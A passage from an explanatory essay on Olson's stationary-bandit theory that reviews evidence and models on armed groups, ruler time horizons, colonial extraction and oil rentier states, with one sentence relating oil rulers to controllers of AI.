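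Henn and colleagues also found that armed groups routinely left tax collection, justice and village administration to the customary chief, especially where he had a lot of power over the villagers, or shared their ethnicity when the group did not. As a group gained experience, it collected more of the taxes itself and replaced the chief as judge. Unlike the people in Olson's account of the bandit, these villagers already had some government when the groups arrived. A court that a surveyor records under an armed group may therefore be older than the group's rule.

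### Gangs that govern to protect another business

In Medellín, Colombia, gangs settle disputes and provide security in neighbourhoods that also have police and a city government. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with leaders from 30 criminal groups, finds that the gangs govern mainly to protect their drug profits, and that taxing residents' work has little to do with it. An orderly neighbourhood gives the police less reason to come, and residents who are loyal to the gang help keep its business safe. The usual explanation is instead that gangs fill a gap left by the state, which implies that more policing and better services should push them out.

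Gang leaders might prefer to describe themselves this way, so Blattman and colleagues tested the account. The city had redrawn some of its internal borders in 1987, which left some blocks closer to state security than others for the next three decades. The researchers found that gangs governed more in the closer blocks, primarily in neighbourhoods where potential drug profits were greatest. If gangs only filled gaps left by the state, they should have governed less in those blocks. The finding is what the leaders' account implies, since a gang with more police nearby and more to lose has the strongest reason to keep the streets quiet.

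They also ran an experiment in which the city intensified its governance in selected neighbourhoods for two years. Gang rule did not decrease. This is weaker evidence than the growth they found along the old borders, because it shows only that gang rule did not shrink, and two years is a short time to displace a gang that may have been there for decades. Both tests also come from a single city with an unusually long history of organized crime.

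The Medellín gangs complicate the argument from encompassing interests because they provide order without depending on their subjects' output. A gang that lives on drug profits protects residents from burglars so that they will not call the police, and it would do so even if they produced nothing. This motive gives the gang no reason to care whether residents are educated or prosperous, and the gang would have no reason to keep order if the police could no longer threaten the drug business or if residents could no longer help the police do so.

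### Several bandits on one road

A group that taxes without a monopoly has less reason for restraint, as in the earlier example of two autocrats taxing the same people. The clearest field evidence comes from Indonesian roads. For *The Simple Economics of Extortion* (2009), Olken and Barron sent surveyors with truck drivers on 304 of their regular trips through two provinces, including Aceh. The surveyors saw the drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants.

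A truck has to pass every checkpoint on its route, so each officer is a small monopolist with the same incentive as those autocrats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers make 100 − P trips a month, where P is the total they pay in bribes per trip. A single officer who controlled the whole road would charge 50. Drivers would make 50 trips, and he would collect 2,500. If nine officers each choose their own bribe, each charges 10. The total rises to 90, drivers make only 10 trips, and the nine officers together collect 900. Economists call this double marginalization. Drivers would gain if one officer took over the road, and so would the officers as a group.

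If five of the nine checkpoints close, the remaining four officers each raise their bribe to 20, because fewer others are taking money from the same driver. The total per trip falls to 80, and traffic doubles to 20 trips. If officers charged a customary rate instead, closing some checkpoints would leave the bribe at the others unchanged. A change in the number of checkpoints can therefore show whether officers set prices like monopolists.

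Olken and Barron used changes in the number of police and military checkpoints that seemed unrelated to the trucks themselves. The payments they found were consistent with double marginalization and also with hold-up, in which an officer exploits a driver who has already committed himself. A driver near the end of his route would lose the money he had paid at all the earlier posts if he turned back. The officers also charged different drivers different amounts, and some offered a choice of pricing schemes in which a fixed payment bought a lower charge later.

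The study supports one part of Olson's theory by showing that armed officials took more from each trip when they did not coordinate. But the officers offered drivers little beyond permission to pass, and no single extorter ever took over the road, so Olken and Barron could not observe whether one would have repaired it. The officers were also salaried state employees, whose main income did not depend on how many trucks came through.

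### Settling down and being driven out

The Vikings are a much older case of robbers who came to tax. Their crews faced the roving bandits' problem, and new crews would keep joining, like boats on an open fishery, until raiding was barely profitable. Over time, Viking leaders moved from raiding to collecting tribute, and then to settling and ruling. In the early eleventh century, the Danish king Cnut ruled England and taxed it. The number of raids and the amounts taken varied in ways that fit Olson's account.

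The Viking case is much weaker evidence than the Congolese price rises. The records of raids and payments are patchy, and many came from the victims. Vikings also had other reasons to settle, including farmland and quarrels at home, and there is no comparison group of similar raiders who had the same opportunities but could not keep rivals out. The theory can make sense of this history, but so can many other theories.

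Congo offers a better test in the opposite direction, where an army took territory from a settled bandit. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) studies the Forces Démocratiques de Libération du Rwanda (FDLR), a group with roots among the soldiers and militiamen who carried out the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The FDLR was reputed to be one of the most brutal groups in the region and had weak ties to the Congolese population, so goodwill is unlikely to explain any restraint it showed.

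Yet in the chiefdom of Basile, in South Kivu, the FDLR behaved like a government. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reported that in 2008 the group taxed every surveyed village it controlled, ran courts in nearly all of them and rarely pillaged any. In 2009 about 22,000 Congolese soldiers and 8,000 United Nations troops drove it out in Operation Kimia II, and it retreated to a nearby forest. The army could stop it from collecting taxes but was too thinly spread to guard the villages at night.

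The rebels then robbed the people they had been taxing. The share of these villages that the FDLR pillaged in a year rose from about 5 percent to 34 percent, but hardly changed elsewhere. Raiders came at night, took food, cattle and household goods, and often abducted villagers to carry the loot. In the 2024 study, Henn and colleagues estimated that the operation raised the yearly chance of kidnapping in a targeted village by 24 percentage points and of rape by 18 points. The increase lasted four to five years. Villagers paid less tax, about $10,600 per village each year instead of $17,900, but they now paid it informally to officers of a state that could not protect them.

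The researchers checked whether war or revenge could explain the raids. They found no rise in attempts to retake territory and no clear rise in attacks meant to punish villagers, and the rebels avoided villages where the army was based. FDLR units elsewhere in the region did not start pillaging more, and neither did other armed groups in the same villages. A former fighter gave the researchers his own version of Olson's theory: "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it."

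The raids are harder to interpret than that remark suggests. The operation shortened the time the FDLR could expect to profit from these villages, but it also cut off the group's income and drove it into a forest, where it needed food. Hungry men might have raided however long they expected to stay. The evidence on the FDLR's rule also comes from only 18 villages in the survey, all in one remote district. Still, the rebels had the guns to pillage those villages before 2009 and mostly did not. Need alone does not explain this restraint, because a group that taxes a village could rob it as well.

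Henn and colleagues also looked at villages where the state regained control through the peace agreement instead of by force. Violence there did not rise in the short or medium run, and the state's tax revenue grew. But the agreement had given rebel leaders positions in the army and the government in exchange for leaving, which made it more attractive for others to form armed groups. Over the following years, new armed groups multiplied and former rebels in the army mutinied.

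## Why the ruler must expect to stay

After the army drove them out and they could no longer count on next year's tax, the rebels in Basile turned to robbing the villages they had taxed. A ruler's time horizon is how far ahead he takes income into account. Olson's settled robber leaves a farmer his ox because he expects a share of the harvests it will help to grow. A robber who expects to be gone before those harvests would do better to take the ox.

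### How much patience restraint requires

McGuire and Olson's equations describe a single typical year, so they can't be used to work out how long a ruler must expect to stay. Skaperdas (2011) points out in *Proprietary Public Finance* that their model therefore contains no formal argument for Olson's best-known claim, that a stationary bandit is better than a roving one.

A simple version of the argument takes a few lines. Suppose that a ruler who taxes with restraint collects T every year. If he seizes everything within reach instead, including savings, oxen and seed corn, he gets a larger amount, S, but only once. His subjects then produce little and hide what they can, so in each later year he gets a smaller amount, s. He counts a unit of next year's income as worth δ units today, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that economists call a discount factor. The two policies are worth

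taxing: T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

seizing: S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that taxing pays at least as well when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the ruler gives up this year by holding back. In return he collects T − s more in every later year, and he gains overall only if he values that later revenue enough to outweigh the loss.

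Suppose, using invented numbers, that S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 2/3. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 to the ruler and seizing is worth 190, so he taxes. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110, so he seizes.

Even a patient ruler will have a low δ if he is likely to lose power. Suppose he would value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's if he were sure to keep ruling, and his chance of still ruling then is p. His δ is then 0.95p. With the numbers above he needs p to be at least 0.70, so he will seize if he expects a yearly risk of overthrow above about 30 percent. If he is perfectly patient, so that only overthrow matters, a δ of 2/3 means that he expects to collect for three years on average. Three years of tax bring in 120, the same as one year of looting followed by two lean years.

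The required δ is (S − T)/(S − s), so it also depends on the country. If people have saved more and S is 200, it rises to about 0.84, because there is more to seize. If a better tax office raises T to 55, it falls to 0.5, because a ruler who can tax efficiently has less reason to loot. If seizure does little damage and s is 25, it rises to 0.8. If s were as high as T, as it might be if machines produced the income, no amount of patience would be enough.

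A ruler can seize some assets and leave others. Olson argued that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure gains by confiscating any asset worth more now than the tax it would yield during that tenure. He would take an ox that sells for 20 and adds 3 a year to his tax receipts if he expected to rule for five years, but leave it if he expected to rule for ten. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), which Olson co-wrote, adds two less visible kinds of seizure. An insecure autocrat can print money to spend on himself, which takes value from everyone who holds cash, and he can refuse to repay his debts.

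### Promises that nobody believes

Farmers also have to look ahead, because they plant before they know what the ruler will take. A farmer who expects to lose his crop won't grow one. The ruler would like to promise a moderate tax, but he can't make that promise binding, as a merchant can with a contract, because an autocrat can override his own courts.

Grossman and Noh (1988), in *Proprietary Public Finance, Political Competition, and Reputation*, worked out which promises people would believe. In their model, producers first decide how much to make for the market, and the ruler then sets the tax. Once the goods exist, he would get the most that year by taking all of them. If he ever does, people expect him to do it again and stop producing for the market. Here S is the whole output, T is a fraction x of it, and s is zero. The only reason the ruler discounts the future is that he may lose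 power, so δ is his chance of surviving from one period to the next. The patience condition then reduces to

x ≥ 1 − δ

A ruler with a 90 percent chance of surviving can credibly promise a tax as low as 10 percent. With a 60 percent chance, he can't credibly promise less than 40 percent, because people know he would do better by taking everything. Suppose a tax of 50 percent would bring in the most revenue, but the ruler has only a 30 percent chance of surviving. Nobody will believe a promise to tax less than 70 percent. In the version of the model where output is proportional to the share of income people keep, he collects about 16 percent less at that rate than he would at 50 percent. He would charge less if people believed he would stick to it.

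In Grossman and Noh's model, a ruler with a short horizon almost never confiscates anything, but his taxes are high and his country is poor because his subjects take into account that he might. The historical record of such a ruler should therefore show high taxes and poverty, with few confiscations.

In this model, the ruler's survival also depends partly on his own policy. He is more likely to stay in power if people expect to live better under him than under his rivals, so a ruler with rivals taxes below the revenue-maximizing rate and spends more on productive services. But competition can push the tax rate down only to the lowest rate a ruler can credibly promise. If chaotic politics or a threat of invasion makes him likely to fall however well he governs, that lowest rate is high, and more competition does not lower it.

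Skaperdas's own model is gloomier, because in it producers protect themselves from the ruler much as they do from bandits. Under anarchy everybody is either a producer or a bandit. A producer divides his time between working and guarding, and keeps a fraction of his output equal to the fraction of his time he spends guarding. He does best by splitting his time equally, which leaves him with a quarter of what he could produce in a full day's work. A ruler then hires guards and removes the bandits. Total output rises by 60 percent, but the ruler takes the whole increase, and each subject still keeps only a quarter of what he could produce in a full day.

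Producers can also end up with less under a ruler than under anarchy. Suppose the ruler is better than bandits at finding hidden grain, so that a producer who spends half his time on guard keeps only a quarter of his output instead of half. Producers respond by guarding for two-thirds of their time and end up with 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 0.25 under anarchy. Boaz Moselle and Benjamin Polak had already concluded in 2001 that a predatory state can leave people worse off than anarchy.

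The exact losses depend on a convenient formula, and Skaperdas gives no evidence that rulers are generally better than bandits at finding grain. But the model does show a gap in Olson's case for the stationary bandit. His subjects gain from his long stay only if he limits what he takes and they believe he will. Otherwise they spend their time hiding things from a thief who is better at finding them.

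### Do rulers who last behave better?

Nobody can observe how long an autocrat expects to rule, so Clague and colleagues used the time he had already ruled as a stand-in. They reasoned that an officer obeys an autocrat mainly because he expects the other officers to obey. When a new man has just declared himself ruler, nobody is sure what the others will do, but after ten years of obedience everyone expects it to continue.

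Their figures on coups for 1948 to 1982 support this. An autocrat faced a 32 percent chance of a coup attempt in his first year and 20 percent in his second, but less than 10 percent in most years after the sixth. The 32 percent risk is close to the level at which the ruler in the numerical example would start to loot, but the comparison is rough because some of those attempts failed. A new ruler who expects the danger to pass also has more reason to wait than one who thinks it permanent.

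They then compared tenure with six signs of how safe property and contracts were, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s:

- the share of a country's money that people kept in banks instead of in cash;
- two ratings that firms sold to foreign investors, covering such things as the risk of expropriation;
- bankers' ratings of the risk that the government would default;
- how fast the currency lost value;
- the gap between the official exchange rate and the black-market rate.

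Longer rule by an autocrat was associated with safer property on all six measures, after allowing for income per head, and three of the six associations were statistically significant. The pattern was the same for the time a ruling group had held power, which counts a king and the son who succeeds him, or successive leaders of one party, as a single spell. Counting by group fits some regimes better. A Mexican president in the heyday of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) served a single six-year term, but the party expected to rule for much longer.

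Cause could also run the other way, because rulers may last longer when they govern well. Clague and colleagues argue that any such bias would make their result look weaker. An autocrat can pay the soldiers and allies he depends on with seized property, so some of the long-serving rulers in their data probably survived by looting. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason* (Treisman 2012) found that faster economic growth improves a leader's odds of staying in office in the short run. Clague and colleagues did control for income, and they report further tests for reverse causation. Even so, with three clear results out of six, their study gives the theory moderate support.

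Their data on democracies suggest that how long a government is expected to last matters, as well as its form. Older democracies protected property better than young ones. In countries that switched between autocracy and democracy, the autocratic periods had lower inflation, a better score on one of the two investor ratings, and a larger share of people's money kept in banks. Only 21 countries switched, and timing may explain part of the result. Generals tended to hand over power when the economy was doing well and seize it when it was doing badly, so new democracies often began when the economy had more room to get worse.

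*The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) found nearly the opposite of what Olson's argument would suggest. In 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009, the longer a ruler had been in office, the slower the economy grew, the higher inflation was and the less democratic the institutions became. The paper illustrates the pattern with Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Ivory Coast, Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, Muammar Gaddafi in Libya and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe. In all four countries, income per head did fairly well early in the reign and later fell steeply. Libya's income per head in 2008, after 39 years of Gaddafi, was about a third of its level in the mid-1960s, despite the country's oil.

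The 2012 version of the study offers an explanation that would reconcile its findings with Olson's theory. As a ruler grows old, his horizon shrinks and he turns back into a roving bandit. Clague and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt that old age matters so much. An American man of 80 could expect to live for more than five more years, and a coup threatens most autocrats more than natural death does. The published version, *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden 2014), relies on two other explanations. Nobody dares to bring a dictator bad news, so he makes decisions on worse and worse information, and long possession of power changes his personality. A ruler affected in either way could have a long horizon and still ruin the country, because he would no longer know what was good for his own revenue.

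The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of tenure, which gives much more weight to a ruler's first three years than to the three years after the tenth. Papaioannou and van Zanden focused on presidents who had already lasted eight or ten years. The first study mostly shows that rulers behave better once they are secure, and the second shows that economies decline later under the same rulers. Olson also thought that autocracies would rarely perform well for more than a generation, because nobody can be certain of the succession in a dictatorship.

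### Rubber in the Congo, sugar in Java

Some colonial companies held territories almost as private rulers. In the 1890s Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo Free State as his own property, gave companies the exclusive right to collect rubber from wild vines in parts of its northern forest. The companies used armed guards and took hostages to make villagers bring in the rubber, and paid their agents partly by the amount collected. By Olson's definition each company had a monopoly on theft in its territory, but its agents gained nothing if a village was still prosperous twenty years later.

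In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero compared places on either side of the old concession borders. The borders had been drawn arbitrarily, so the two sides should have been similar before the concessions. People inside the former concessions today have less education, less wealth and worse health. Their village chiefs provide fewer public goods and are less likely to be elected.

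The Dutch also used forced labour in Java, where from 1830 they made villages grow crops for export. Sugar cane has to reach a mill soon after cutting, so the colonial government set up factories among the fields and needed cane for them every season. Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken (2020), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, found that areas near these factories are now richer, more industrialized and better educated than similar places that could have had a factory but did not. Villages that had to grow cane also have more schools than their neighbours.

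The contrast fits the patience condition. A company that strips wild vines can collect most of their value quickly, while the owner of a sugar mill loses his investment if the surrounding villages collapse. But neither study measured time horizons, and the products differed in other ways. A mill brings roads and jobs that a rubber collection post does not, even if the two owners are equally patient. Dell and Olken also compared places that were all under Dutch rule, so their result is not evidence that forced labour left the Javanese better off than they would have been without it.

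### Secure rulers who did harm

Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for about a quarter of a century, and Mao ruled China for even longer. Neither was about to leave, yet their policies caused famines that killed millions of people who could have been producing something to tax. The economist Tyler Cowen uses the two men as an objection to Olson in *Are stationary bandits better?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He says Olson's argument assumes that the settled bandit is something like a profit-maximizer, while Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power or something more idiosyncratic.

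A defender of Olson could reply that power needs steel and soldiers, which need a productive economy, and Stalin did build factories very fast. That reply supports the theory's prediction that rulers will invest, but it doesn't show that they will provide for their subjects. A ruler can care about the country's total output and still starve the peasants whose grain pays for the machinery, if he expects to gain more from the machinery than he loses from their deaths.

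Security can also lead a ruler to tax more heavily. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu, 2005) models a ruler whose spending on roads or courts this year raises output only next year. If citizens can easily replace him, he keeps taxes low and builds little, because someone else may collect the return. If they can hardly replace him at all, he has a reason to build, but he taxes so heavily that people invest less. In the model, the economy does best when he is moderately hard to replace.

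Acemoglu's model has another outcome, in which citizens can easily remove the ruler but let him tax heavily as long as he spends enough of the money on public goods. Acemoglu thinks this best describes the rich democracies, where taxes take a large share of income. The ruler's hold on office is weak in both this case and the bad one, but here he can expect to stay if he provides enough public goods, whereas in the bad case he may be thrown out whatever he does.

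Cowen's second point is that a settled ruler has more to lose than a bandit passing through, so he may resist liberalization more fiercely for fear that a richer and freer society would overthrow him. This objection weakens the theory more than the first because it keeps Olson's assumption that the ruler is self-interested and rational. If prosperity helps the opposition, a ruler who plans to stay for a long time may want most to prevent it.

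### When growth threatens the ruler

Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, turned this fear into an equation. The ruling group in his model receives a fraction a of the country's income. Public goods raise that income, but they also help the opposition to organize, which raises the chance of losing power, π. Let W be how much more it is worth to be in power than out of it. The rulers stop spending when

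a × (dY/dG) = 1 + δ × (dπ/dG) × W

Without the last term this is the reciprocal rule, and a group with half of the country's income would stop when another unit of public goods added 2 to income. Suppose that each unit also raises the chance of losing power by one percentage point, and that W is 100 (again, invented numbers). If δ is 0.5, the group stops when another unit adds 3. If δ is 0.9, it stops at 3.8. The more patient group builds less because it puts more weight on the years of power it might lose. The true gap is wider, because W also grows with patience and this example holds it fixed.

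A larger share of income has mixed effects for the same reason. It gives the group more of the return on a road but also makes office more valuable, so the group may build more or less. Natural resources discourage building in the model because they make power more valuable without making roads or schools more productive. Robinson expects rulers to be most predatory where power brings large benefits, resources are plentiful, few people are educated and politics is unstable. He offers this as a reason why governments promoted development in East Asia but not in much of Africa.

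The opposition could in principle buy the ruler's consent by promising him a pension out of the growth that unseats him. This promise fails because nobody could force the new rulers to keep it, just as nobody can force an autocrat to keep a promise of low taxes. The ruling group can also share income with its opponents to calm them, but Robinson found that it still generally built too little.

Robinson's result about patience follows partly from his basic model's assumption that public goods last only one year. Patience therefore makes the ruler care more about losing power but adds nothing to the return on a road. A road that lasted thirty years would give a patient ruler another reason to build.

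In Hyungmin Park's model in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship* (2024), infrastructure is durable. The dictator's investment creates skilled jobs, and parents pay for schooling so that their children can get them. Schooling spreads democratic values, which make people more willing to join an uprising. While the country is poor, few people are educated, so the dictator is safe and invests a lot. As the country develops, he invests less and less, and beyond a certain point he invests nothing. Growth settles at a middling level.

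In Park's model, a more farsighted dictator chooses a lower final level of development, contrary to Olson's prediction, because he will accept a poorer country in exchange for more years in power. This result depends on the threat from the middle class. Without that threat, the economy either develops fully or declines, depending on whether investment is profitable enough and the regime stable enough.

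Hyungmin Park illustrates the early and late stages with Stalin's industrial drive and the later Soviet decline, and with the South Korean dictatorship of Park Chung-hee. The author says the Korean regime performed worse in every respect after a new constitution in 1972 secured its long-term rule. This example is not convincing, because he also reports that South Korea and the three other "Asian tigers" grew by more than 6 percent a year for three decades, so any slowdown was mild. South Korea's dictators went on developing the economy that eventually helped to remove them, and the author's model has to explain why they did not stop sooner.

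In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2006) argue that a ruling elite blocks new technology and institutions only when political competition is limited and the elite's power is also under threat. An elite with strong competitors risks being replaced if it falls behind, and a thoroughly entrenched one has nothing to fear from growth. A foreign threat also discourages blocking, because a backward country may lose a war. They use the argument to explain why Britain and Germany industrialized in the nineteenth century while the aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. South Korea, with a hostile neighbour to the north, would fit the same pattern. If they are right, even a ruler who expects to stay for a long time may not build if building would threaten his position.

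Treisman's findings suggest that an individual dictator has less to fear from growth than in Robinson's and Park's models. Higher income tends to bring more democratic government, but with a delay of ten to twenty years, and usually only after the leader in office has gone. Until then, growth helps him stay in power. A dictator who cares only about his own reign can therefore build roads and schools and leave the political consequences to his successor. A royal family or ruling party that expects to govern for generations can't ignore those consequences. Clague and colleagues argued that a ruler who hopes to pass power to his son has a strong reason to protect his subjects' property. But he may also have a stronger reason than other rulers to stop them from becoming educated and organized enough to reject his son.

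## What happened to subjects when rulers lived on oil

Robinson's model predicts that rulers with natural resources will build less, and oil states are a good place to check that prediction. They are also relevant to controllers of AI because they are the closest observed case of rulers whose income does not depend on most of their subjects' work. A few thousand people, many of them foreigners, can pump and ship oil worth billions of dollars a year, and most of the money goes straight to the government.

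Income that reaches a ruler without depending on his subjects' work is a rent. The economist Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi narrowed it in a 1987 book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In his definition, the rents go directly to the state, and only a few people help to generate them while everyone else distributes or spends them. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, points out that this definition also fits many exporters of copper and other minerals. It usually excludes crop exporters, because private farmers earn the money and farming needs many workers.

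Writers on rentier states claim that people who pay no taxes get less say in how they are governed, and that a ruler who does not need his subjects' work gives them fewer services. These claims are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other; for example, a sultan can build excellent hospitals without ever holding an election.

### Do untaxed people get less say?

Historians have argued that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings were trying to raise taxes. A ruler with oil can avoid taxing his subjects, and Luciani and others reasoned that untaxed subjects would have less cause to demand an account of how he spends the money. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, doubted this. He found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but little pressure for democracy.

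Ross listed other ways oil might keep an autocrat in power. The government can use the money for patronage, for more police and soldiers, or to stop independent businesses and associations from forming. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the schooling and skilled jobs that make people better at organizing.

Ross tested for this effect using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He compared a country's score with its fuel exports five years earlier, as a percentage of national income. He controlled for its score and income per head five years earlier, the Muslim share of its population, and whether it was a rich industrial democracy. Each extra percentage point of fuel exports lowered the later score by about 0.035. Kuwait's fuel exports were about 46 percent of its national income in 1995, and a country that dependent on oil would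 lose about 1.5 points.

The estimated damage was greater in poor countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people with no previous oil exports that found a field yielding $10 billion a year. He estimated that it would lose 0.93 points over five years if its income per head were $800, and 0.16 points if it were $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did no harm, as we would expect from Beblawi's definition.

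The evidence that oil works through taxes is weaker. Ross found that countries raising more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic. Controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Military spending accounted for about 6 percent, so most of the oil effect had some other cause. The effect of taxes also faded when he looked more than a year or so ahead.

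Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. His main result therefore depends heavily on comparing oil countries with other countries, which may differ from them for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that unmeasured, permanent differences between countries were probably biasing the results of the whole body of research. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with its own past and found no evidence that oil or minerals made countries more authoritarian.

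Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and models. They conceded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found that autocracies with more oil had since been less likely to become democracies. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments took control of it in the 1970s, so many oil-producing countries became rentier states by Mahdavy's definition only then. This explanation is convincing because it follows from that definition. It also means the evidence for the claim comes from a few decades rather than two centuries.

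Even in those decades, oil did not have the same effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) counts hundreds of studies of the subject since 2001. The safest reading of them is that oil helps autocrats who are already in power stay there, which is a narrower claim than that oil makes countries undemocratic.

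### Does the ruler stop providing?

Olson's theory bears more directly on services than on political rights. Suppose that the autocrat in the earlier worked example also receives an oil income of R. He now wants to maximize

R + tY − G

Oil revenue R does not depend on the ruler's tax rate or his spending on public goods, so his best choices are the same as before. He still taxes at 50 percent, spends 6.25 on public goods and gains a net 6.25 from doing so, which means that oil alone does not remove Olson's reason for providing them.

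Oil does give him much more to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is 100. Suppose too that, as in Robinson's model, providing public goods adds a chance π that he loses power, in this case before he collects anything. Without oil he would take almost any risk, because in this example nobody produces anything to tax unless he provides public goods. With oil he has 100 if he provides nothing and 106.25 if he provides them and survives. Providing them pays only if

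(1 − π) × 106.25 > 100

If π is more than about 6 percent, the ruler does better by providing nothing. He may also decide that taxes are not worth collecting when oil brings in so much, as Congolese armed groups did when they had easy income from coltan.

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) points out that the two main bodies of theory about oil states contradict each other on whether rulers will provide services. Economists' formal models predict neglect, because the ruler gains relatively little from a productive population and fears an educated one. Rentier state theorists, who mostly studied the Middle East, expect rulers to spend oil money on generous welfare to keep people quiet.

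Comparisons between countries have not settled the matter. Most find that countries rich in resources have worse health and schooling than others with the same income per head. But oil raises income per head almost immediately, while a country needs decades to train teachers and nurses. These studies therefore compare newly rich oil states with countries that grew rich slowly and built schools along the way. The few studies that avoid this mistake find that resources improve health and education.

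Comparing towns that share the same laws and national government avoids some of these problems. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compared Brazilian municipalities with different amounts of oil. Towns with more oil received more revenue, mostly royalties from the national oil company, Petrobras, and reported spending more on public services. Yet household surveys and administrative records showed that social transfers, infrastructure, public services and household incomes rose by less than the reported spending implied, if they rose at all.

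Some of the money was probably stolen. An earlier version of the study, Caselli and Michaels (2009), used media and federal police reports and found that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors. Allegations are not convictions, and reporters may look harder at a town that has suddenly become rich. But theft would explain how a town could report spending that its residents never noticed.

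The Brazilian study does not show whether tax money would have been spent better. The economist Luis Martínez made that comparison in Colombia, where municipalities receive oil royalties and collect property tax. Royalties change with world oil prices, and tax revenue changes with official updates of property values, so neither change depends much on a mayor's competence. He found that extra tax revenue improved local public services more than the same amount of extra royalties did.

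Olson's theory suggests one reason: a mayor who depends on property tax gets some of the gain when a better school makes houses more valuable. Another possible reason is that taxpayers watch their money more closely. The political scientist Laura Paler examined this in *Keeping the Public Purse*, an experiment in a district of Java. Her team ran an awareness campaign that described the local budget to some randomly chosen people as tax money and to others as a windfall. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the local leader. People in the windfall group also cared about misuse once they had information about spending, so ignorance may partly explain why people are usually indifferent to how windfalls are spent.

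These local governments all held elections, and voters could punish a mayor who neglected them. Residents of an oil-rich dictatorship can't do that, so the studies may understate how badly an autocrat would use the same money.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Some oil-rich autocrats have nevertheless looked after their subjects very well. Eibl and Hertog begin with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had rents slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were desperately poor when their rulers took power, Sultan Qaboos in Oman in 1970 and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea in 1979.

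In 1971, 159 of every thousand children born alive in Oman died young. By 2010 the figure was 9, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. President Obiang's small entourage kept the oil money, most people remained in abject poverty, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

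The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two rulers, because Qaboos had about 25 more years to spend oil money. Oman began exporting oil in the late 1960s, while Equatorial Guinea became a large producer only in the 1990s. But Oman began building schools and hospitals within days of Qaboos's coup, and Equatorial Guinea's government had been collecting large rents for more than a decade by 2010. Country size doesn't explain the gap either. A small population is cheaper to provide for when oil is plentiful, but Equatorial Guinea has fewer people than Oman and had about as much rent per person.

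### Why Oman's rulers changed their minds

Oman had oil before the generous Sultan Qaboos came to power. His father, Sultan Said, refused to share the new wealth and repeatedly stalled the few health and education projects he had begun. In the 1968 budget he gave defence 75 percent of spending, health 1.3 percent and education 0.8 percent. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." The formal models assume that rulers reason this way.

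A left-wing rebellion began in Dhofar, in southern Oman, in 1965. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to take over all of Oman and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. They complained above all that Oman remained undeveloped while oil revenue grew and people elsewhere in the Gulf lived better. A second movement appeared in 1969 and recruited discontented young people in northern Oman. When it attacked soldiers there in 1970, Qaboos and his British backers overthrew his father.

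The new sultan, Qaboos, started providing schools, clinics and water almost at once. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending had more than doubled by 1971 but was still only 92 percent of revenue. Qaboos could pay for both soldiers and schools. In 1975 he spent more than 500 million rials, over ten times the 1971 total, and 45 percent of it went on defence and security. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels in Dhofar.

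Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil-rich rulers provide generous welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government. They expect an oil-rich ruler who faces no such threat to keep the money for a narrow circle. A threatened ruler can use repression, but his soldiers may defect or the fighting may spread. He can also weaken support for the rebels by giving ordinary people some of what the rebels promise. Oil lets him pay for clinics without taxing his allies or cutting the army. A ruler without oil may want to do the same but lack the money. Separatists, by contrast, are unlikely to accept a clinic in place of their own country, and governments usually treat their movements as a military problem.

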